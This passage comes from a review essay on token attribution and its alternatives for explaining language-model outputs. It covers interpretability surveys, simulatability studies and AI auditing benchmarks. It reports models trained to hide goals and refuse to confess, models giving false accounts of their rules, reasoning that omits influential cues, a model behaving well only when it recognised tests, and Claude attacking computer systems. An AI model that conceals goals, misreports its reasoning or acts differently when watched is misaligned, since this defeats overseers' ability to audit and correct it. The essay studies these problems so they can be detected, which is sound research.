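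The conservation rule is also too broad to distinguish between methods for transformers, because it keeps the total the same from layer to layer but doesn't determine how the total is divided. LRP and DePass, for example, both preserve the total at a neuron but divide it differently.

Sarpong and Commey treat attention as at best partial attribution, because it shows where a model attends but not why that matters for the prediction. They name attention rollout and a version of LRP as the standard methods for transformers, but leave both out of their large table of methods and axioms.

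They leave out mechanistic interpretability because it studies what a model computes rather than which inputs mattered, and doesn't produce a score for each input. But they cover conductance, which uses the same integral as Integrated Gradients to divide the change in output among the neurons of a layer. They also mention Neuron Shapley as a borderline case. Both methods apply the mathematics of token attribution to a model's internals, as one would expect from the unified framework.

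### Two criteria for mechanistic work

Barez and colleagues, whose survey also appeared in 2026, ask whether understanding how models work makes those models safer. They set two criteria for mechanistic analysis. It must study a model's internals, such as its activations, components or learned parameters, and it must support causal claims by intervening, for example by removing or replacing an activation.

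They compare four approaches, paraphrased here:

| Approach | What it does | Strengths | Uses and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | examine outputs for many inputs | fast, with broad coverage | good for monitoring and spotting new faults, but not for studying internal steps |
| Input attribution | finds the inputs with most influence | gives token-level results at scale | good for auditing and debugging, but doesn't explain the computation |
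| Concept-based methods, including probes | find human concepts in activations, or build them in | show what a model encodes and where to intervene | good for early detection, but mechanistic only with an intervention |
| Mechanistic methods, including circuits and sparse autoencoders | analyse internal computation and its causes | can reveal algorithms and allow targeted changes | expensive, and best combined with other methods |

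The table does not include attention maps, but Barez and colleagues discuss them in their history of the field and mention them again as one way to present mechanistic findings.

They treat input attribution briefly. They recommend it for deciding what to investigate first, for debugging and for initial audits, but consider it insufficient when a safety question requires explaining the model's internal computation. They also cite evidence that attribution methods give conflicting results and that some methods' results hardly change when the model's parameters do.

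This judgment is fair about what token scores can show but weaker on reliability, because the attribution techniques that Barez and colleagues name in the passage all date from 2017 or earlier. The passage doesn't assess AttnLRP, ContextCite or other methods developed for language models, even though the survey covers work up to mid-2026.

### Methods on the border

Applying the two criteria strictly to each method on its own gives some odd results:

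| Method | Studies internals? | Intervenes? | Where Barez and colleagues put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and SHAP | no | yes, on the input | input attribution |
| Probe | yes | no | concept-based |
| Sparse autoencoder | yes | no | mechanistic |
| Logit lens | yes | no | mechanistic |
| Attribution patching | yes | estimates the effect of an intervention | mechanistic |
| Activation patching | yes | yes | mechanistic |

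The two criteria give the same answers for probes and sparse autoencoders, but Barez and colleagues put them in different categories. They explain that descriptive methods often supply the targets for later interventions. Researchers do test features from sparse autoencoders by strengthening or suppressing them, but they can do the same with the direction that a probe finds. Later in the survey, Barez and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability more loosely, as the study of how a model computes its output, without mentioning intervention. That definition fits their choice of topics better than the two criteria do.

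The distinction is least clear at the embeddings. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt changes only the input, while overwriting the embedding of "Dallas" with that of "Oakland" changes an internal vector and so meets both criteria. Yet the two experiments give the same output if each city is one token, because a standard transformer receives a token only through its embedding.

Attribution patching shows that the second criterion is a matter of degree. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, without actually replacing it. Barez and colleagues cite Syed and colleagues' work on it twice, once where they say attribution begins to overlap with mechanistic methods and once as an example of circuit discovery.

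They are also inconsistent about training data. They say that tracing an output to training examples doesn't meet their criteria, but give it a full chapter because researchers increasingly combine it with mechanistic work. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, descriptions of activations led auditors to faulty training examples. Token attribution could be included on the same grounds, since Hong and colleagues used DePass to trace the output of an internal classifier back to words in the prompt.

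Both 2026 surveys describe attribution as falling short of causal explanation, but they mean different things by it. Sarpong and Commey are mainly concerned that people will read a score as a fact about the world, such as that low income causes loan defaults. Barez and colleagues want to know what causes what inside the model. Neither concern applies to the narrower question of whether the model would still answer "Austin" without "Dallas", which anyone can test by deleting the word.

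### One method in six schemes

AttnLRP passes a logit's relevance back through the network, including the attention weights, until it reaches the tokens. It would fit into the six schemes as follows:

| Survey | Where AttnLRP belongs | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | decomposition, under local explanation | attention has a separate branch |
| Luo and Specia | gradient-based attribution | it also divides up a total, as vector-based methods do |
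| Palikhe and colleagues | token attribution, under both encoder-only and decoder-only models | one method appears in two branches |
| Zhang, Han and colleagues | input attribution by first-order gradients | LRP rules can also score components |
| Sarpong and Commey | backpropagation, defined by a conservation rule | its softmax step doesn't conserve relevance exactly |
| Barez and colleagues | input attribution | it uses the model's internals but doesn't intervene on them |

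AttnLRP's placement under gradients depends on a 2025 result by Arras and colleagues, who showed that ordinary gradient times input gives the AttnLRP scores if the software treats certain quantities as constants. Before that, decomposition would have been the obvious label. RelP complicates the fourth row because it uses LRP's rules to estimate the effects of patching attention heads and MLP layers.

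All six schemes can treat AttnLRP as a way of scoring inputs. They differ on whether its most important property is that it divides a total among the inputs, that it uses a backward pass, which model it runs on, or that it involves no intervention. None of them would put it under "attention", despite its name.

### What the surveys leave out

Between January and April 2025, Sarpong and Commey searched for papers for their survey, planning to include work published up to the end of 2024. They later added one paper from 2025. Because the search ended about 15 months before the survey appeared, it does not cover DePass, SPEX or the comparison by Arras and colleagues.

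Publication dates don't explain all the gaps. Sarpong and Commey call attribution for large language models an open problem and list no preferred method for it, although their survey period includes Yin and Neubig's contrastive explanations (2022) and ContextCite (2024). None of the survey's four search strings contains "language model", "token" or "attention", and Sarpong and Commey chose papers mainly for their contribution to the general theory.

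They name four difficulties with large language models: choosing a target, choosing the units to score, the amount of computation required, and attributing an answer to worked examples in the prompt. They see no obvious equivalent of the last problem among the methods they cover, but removing one worked example and rerunning the model is leave-one-out with a larger unit. The examples may also interact, which is harder to handle, though methods such as SPEX address interactions between inputs.

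The other schemes also cover little work on generated text. Among the methods Palikhe and colleagues describe, the clearest cases of token attribution for longer outputs are TextGenSHAP, which adapts Shapley values to generated answers, and a study of models that write programs. Both use encoder-decoder models, while most current chatbots are decoder-only. Barez and colleagues report a similar limit in mechanistic work, where most methods for finding circuits explain one token at a time.

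Agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as search engines, fit these categories even less well. None of the 24 methods in Palikhe and colleagues' table is designed to explain an agent's run. Suppose an agent looks up the capital of Texas and then answers "Austin". Token attribution might give most of the credit to the search result, because that text is now part of the input. Explaining why the agent searched for Texas would require treating the search query as a separate output and tracing it back to "Dallas". Barez and colleagues note that interactions across long stretches of generated text are hard to isolate, so circuits don't yet offer an easy alternative.

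## What each explanation is good for in practice

Which method to use depends mainly on what someone wants to know and how much access they have to the model. The table compares token attribution with its three main alternatives.

| Method | Question answered | Access needed | Cost | Claim it can support | Usual way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token attribution | Which parts of the prompt mattered? | weights for gradient methods, probabilities or text for deletion methods | from one backward pass to tens of thousands of runs | the output depends on this passage, compared with a stated baseline | splits credit badly when words interact, and can't show intermediate steps |
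| Activation-based explanation | What information does the model hold at this point? | activations | low for a linear probe, high for training a sparse autoencoder or natural language autoencoder | this information is present here | finds information that the model doesn't use, or adds false details |
| Mechanistic explanation | What steps led to the output? | weights and the ability to change activations | usually the highest, with much of the analysis done by hand | changing this step changes the output | covers only part of the computation, or one of several possible circuits |
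| The model's own account | What reasons does the model give? | text | one extra answer, or nothing if the reasoning is already written | a hypothesis to test | sounds right but leaves out what changed the answer |

Most chatbot users can see only text, so they can edit the prompt or ask the model for its reasons, but they can't compute gradients or read activations. The company that trained the model can use all four approaches, so its staff choose between them based more on cost and reliability.

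### Predicting what a model will do

One test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict the model's behaviour, a property called simulatability. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used more than 2,100 responses to measure how well people predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. People predicted the output for the explained input in one task and for an altered version of that input in the other.

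LIME clearly helped people predict the outputs of a model for tabular data, but there was no such evidence for text. People rated explanations that combined several methods among the best, but these explanations didn't clearly improve their predictions for either kind of data. User ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing what people learn from an explanation.

The gains in Yin and Neubig's later study of GPT-2 were also small. Their test was fairly easy in one respect, because each explanation was for the prediction people had to guess. But GPT-2 was wrong in half of the examples, so people couldn't do well just by choosing the correct word.

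Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared token attribution with models' own explanations, using GPT-5-mini in place of human participants. They took 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage. GPT-5-mini saw the passage, a model's answer to the first question, and the second question. It then predicted the model's second answer, with and without an explanation of the first answer. For token attribution, Hong and Roth used MExGen and put its top-scoring word or sentence into a fixed template. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

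| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence with its top words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Single words did not help here, but whole sentences helped more than the explanations that models wrote after answering. Showing the top three sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. Having another model rewrite the attribution results more fluently cut the gain to about two points.

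It is less clear why the sentences and the written reasoning helped. GPT-5-mini already had the full passage, and the second question was picked at random from those about the same passage. In one example, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the written reasoning had practically given away the answer by stating that the passage didn't mention that office. Llama's reasoning also raised the accuracy of predictions about the other two models by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself, so about three quarters of its benefit wasn't specific to Llama.

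Hong and Roth also trained small models to imitate the larger ones, with and without explanations. The results agreed with the first test for written reasoning but not for token attribution. They acknowledge that it is an open question how closely a language model's predictions match what people would learn.

### Which heat maps people prefer

Sentences have an advantage over single words, but users can also choose the units themselves. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users group words and then calculates approximate Shapley values for the groups. In the paper's example, GPT-4o-mini correctly advises a customer who won't eat raw meat against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. Scoring whole sentences highlighted the two relevant ones. The user wanted to know whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the only dish, so they split the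 sentences into phrases such as "signature and only dish". These phrases scored highly, and the explanation's score on a deletion or insertion test rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

Ten people, six of whom had experience with machine learning, used CafGa to make explanations. Four experts then compared these with automatic explanations from MExGen and PartitionSHAP, a version of SHAP that groups neighbouring words. The experts chose the human-made explanation as the most helpful 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. Novices rated CafGa's ease of use at 3.0 out of 7 and experienced users rated it at 5.0, but both groups said it helped them understand the model.

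The study measured participants' preferences and didn't test whether they could predict the model's answers. People who choose the units may pick ones that fit what they already believe. CafGa shows deletion and insertion curves partly to guard against this, but even when a curve is good, another grouping could give a different impression.

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compares Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and attention rollout on DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, after training it to classify film reviews. Integrated Gradients consistently highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". Attention rollout was the fastest but often highlighted punctuation and the special token at the start of the text. KernelSHAP's scores varied between runs and with small changes in settings. Kancharla recommends Integrated Gradients for practical debugging.

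The study doesn't provide enough evidence for that recommendation. Kancharla judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted words would plausibly influence the model, which is closer to measuring plausibility. Part of the difference in stability also comes from how the methods work, since Integrated Gradients gives the same result every time for the same input and settings, while KernelSHAP usually relies on random samples. The comparison is useful for choosing software to explain a small classifier, but we can learn little from it about chatbots.

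### Audits with several tools

An auditor often has to find out what is wrong with a model without knowing what to look for, which is harder than predicting its next answer. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to discover it. Later experiments replaced the human investigators with AI agents and compared the tools they used. Of three large comparisons from 2026, only *Pando* included token attribution.

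For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and, in most set-ups, use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the behaviour.

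With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another model write the openings of many texts, and the audited model continued them without the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little, and a tool meant to push the model's activations towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%.

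The training method made a large difference. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Among these, the best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on the models with weaker training against confessing, probably because a model that continues raw text can reproduce what the documents said. Tools that read or changed activations also helped on the document-trained models, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal good evidence without helping the agent, which sometimes ignored the tool or couldn't separate the evidence from noise.

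Token attribution would not have suited this benchmark well, because it explains an existing output, and the auditor's main difficulty was finding a prompt that made the model show its behaviour.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) set a task that suits token attribution much better. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. Each prompt described a case using ten properties, such as a car's colour and horsepower, but the rule depended on only one to four of them. An agent saw ten cases with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool for those cases, and had to predict the model's answers to 90 other cases.

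A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third learned to give a false rule based on other properties, and the rest were not trained to explain themselves. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Information added to the ten cases | No training to explain | Trained to give the true rule | Trained to give a false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
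| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient size | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

RelP uses rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, here to score the properties in the prompt instead of the model's components. It was the best tool whenever the model's own explanation was missing or false. It beat the ten cases alone by about four to six points, with a margin of error of roughly two points on each figure. Gradient size beat them by less than three points.

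Token attribution was better at finding the right properties than these accuracies suggest. For models not trained to give explanations, RelP raised the F1 score for naming the properties in the rule from 61.6% to 78.4%. But to predict the answers, the agent needs both the property and its cut-off, and finding that horsepower matters doesn't show whether the cut-off is 150 or 200.

Zhong and colleagues also examined what each tool's scores depended on. Whether a property was part of the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, 19% for gradient size, and no more than about 2% for the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. Scores from the last two mostly reflected which property was present, whether or not the model used it. An AI research agent then tried 78 ways of improving the auditing agent over about 25 hours, but gained only one or two points over RelP and found no new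 kind of useful signal.

*Pando* is the best evidence that token attribution can help an investigator, but its conditions were favourable. The properties were clearly separated, the answer was a single word, and the prompt contained all the information needed to apply the rule. The sparse autoencoders and transcoders were made for ordinary Gemma models, so they may have missed what the extra training added. A hidden loyalty that shows up only in certain conversations would be much harder to find with any of these tools.

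### When the cause is in the prompt

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into the models. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, whose parameter names are misleading. In 26 of 30 answers, it gave the output range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. After an AI investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, Gemma made this mistake in only one of 30 answers.

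The CHIVE system finds such cases automatically and runs 5 to 15 edits on each to look for the cause. A full investigation costs about \$1 to \$2, or less than a tenth of that with cheaper investigator models.

Karvonen and colleagues then used the results to test three tools that read activations: sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

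The tools usually detected both the subject of the edit and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6%. The same kind of tool did help in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit of a deliberately misaligned model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that behaviour added by narrow training leaves unusual concepts in the activations, which an investigator can spot because the prompt doesn't account for them. When the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, an investigator would expect to find it in the activations anyway.

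They didn't test token attribution. Their rules excluded any tool that changed the prompt or the activations, because using one could amount to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to predict. The rules therefore excluded leave-one-out but would have allowed gradient methods, which *Pando* suggests would be worth trying.

For the user, though, running the edit is the obvious choice when it's possible, and token scores can help decide which edit to try. In the `randomNum` case, a heat map might have highlighted `max` and `min`, but it wouldn't have shown that neutral names would fix the mistake. Deleting the names would have broken the code, so a method that only deletes words would have tested this idea poorly. The case supports Barez and colleagues' recommendation to use token attribution for deciding what to investigate.

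### The model's own account

Asking the model for an explanation takes less work than any of these methods, and it can point to causes that nobody thought to test. But a false account can look exactly like a true one. The experimenters in *Pando* knew which explanations were true, but an auditor normally wouldn't.

Researchers have measured this problem by planting cues in prompts. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tried cues such as suggesting an answer or arranging worked examples so that the correct option was always "A". The cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The models' written reasoning gave arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the cues.

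Models trained to reason at length did better, but their written reasoning still often left out what had influenced their answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave such models hints and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

These experiments test whether a cue mattered by comparing answers with and without it, which is leave-one-out with the cue as the unit. Users can therefore check a model's explanation with token attribution whenever the suspected cause is in the prompt. If the explanation gives scientific reasons for choosing "B", but the answer changes when the user deletes "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", the explanation left out something important. The scientific reasons may still have played a part.

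Training may help models give better accounts. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change their own behaviour. Both improved, including on planted hints, which weren't in the training data. But the trained models did no better overall than Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the conversation.

In a further test, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on data about themselves and the same kind of data about the other model. Each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This is evidence against the privileged access hypothesis, that models can use information about themselves that other models lack, at least for these two small models and this kind of training. Training models to write full explanations had mixed results. The explanations helped weaker models predict the behaviour but misled stronger ones, because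 they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

Written reasoning is also becoming less informative in newer models, which leaves auditors with less to check. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and are also better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

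### What researchers recommend

In *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, Molnar argues for returning to Shapley values and similar methods. In his view, mechanistic interpretability "hasn't delivered", especially for people who use language models. He notes that a language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, so methods developed for classifiers still apply. Users can apply these methods without knowing the model's internals, and can choose the units of text and replacements that suit their question. For example, they can treat "Palm Coast" as one unit and replace it with other place names.

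Molnar acknowledges that Shapley values need at least a couple of hundred calls to the model, and that the results are much rougher if a service doesn't provide log-probabilities. If a service returns log-probabilities for text that the user supplies, one call per altered prompt can cover every token of a fixed answer, so a longer answer needn't require more calls.

He shows that these methods are feasible, but not that they serve users better. Hong and Roth's results support part of his case, since sentence scores helped with prediction, and ContextCite showed that scoring sentences can be computationally practical for long prompts. But Hong and Roth's results also count against the word-by-word heat maps that people most often associate with Shapley values. No study described here has compared Shapley values with circuits on a task that ordinary users need to do.

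In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on concrete test tasks. Nanda and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing something more complicated only when these fail.

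Nanda and colleagues' main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behaviour on Anthropic's tests had dropped to 0%, but only because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them. Nanda and colleagues regret having judged sparse autoencoders for so long by how well they rebuilt activations, but still consider them useful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

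One of the test tasks they suggest is predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. That is close to what CHIVE measures, and simply editing the prompt and rerunning the model has done very well on that task. They treat full reverse-engineering as one bet among several, without claiming it is impossible, and say researchers should judge it by its practical results too.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand models' mechanisms fully, but over the past year has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring activations for misaligned behaviour that the model's output doesn't mention, and finding the root causes of incidents such as Claude's attacks on real computer systems.

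According to Lindsey, such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on "what contextual factors drove its decisions". Activation-based methods suit the first question. Token attribution was originally meant to answer something close to the second, but an agent's context may include hundreds of commands and their results. Editing an early message can change every later step, so rerunning the agent is a much less controlled experiment than removing one sentence from a chat prompt. Gradients avoid the rerun, but the investigator must first choose which of the agent's many actions to explain.
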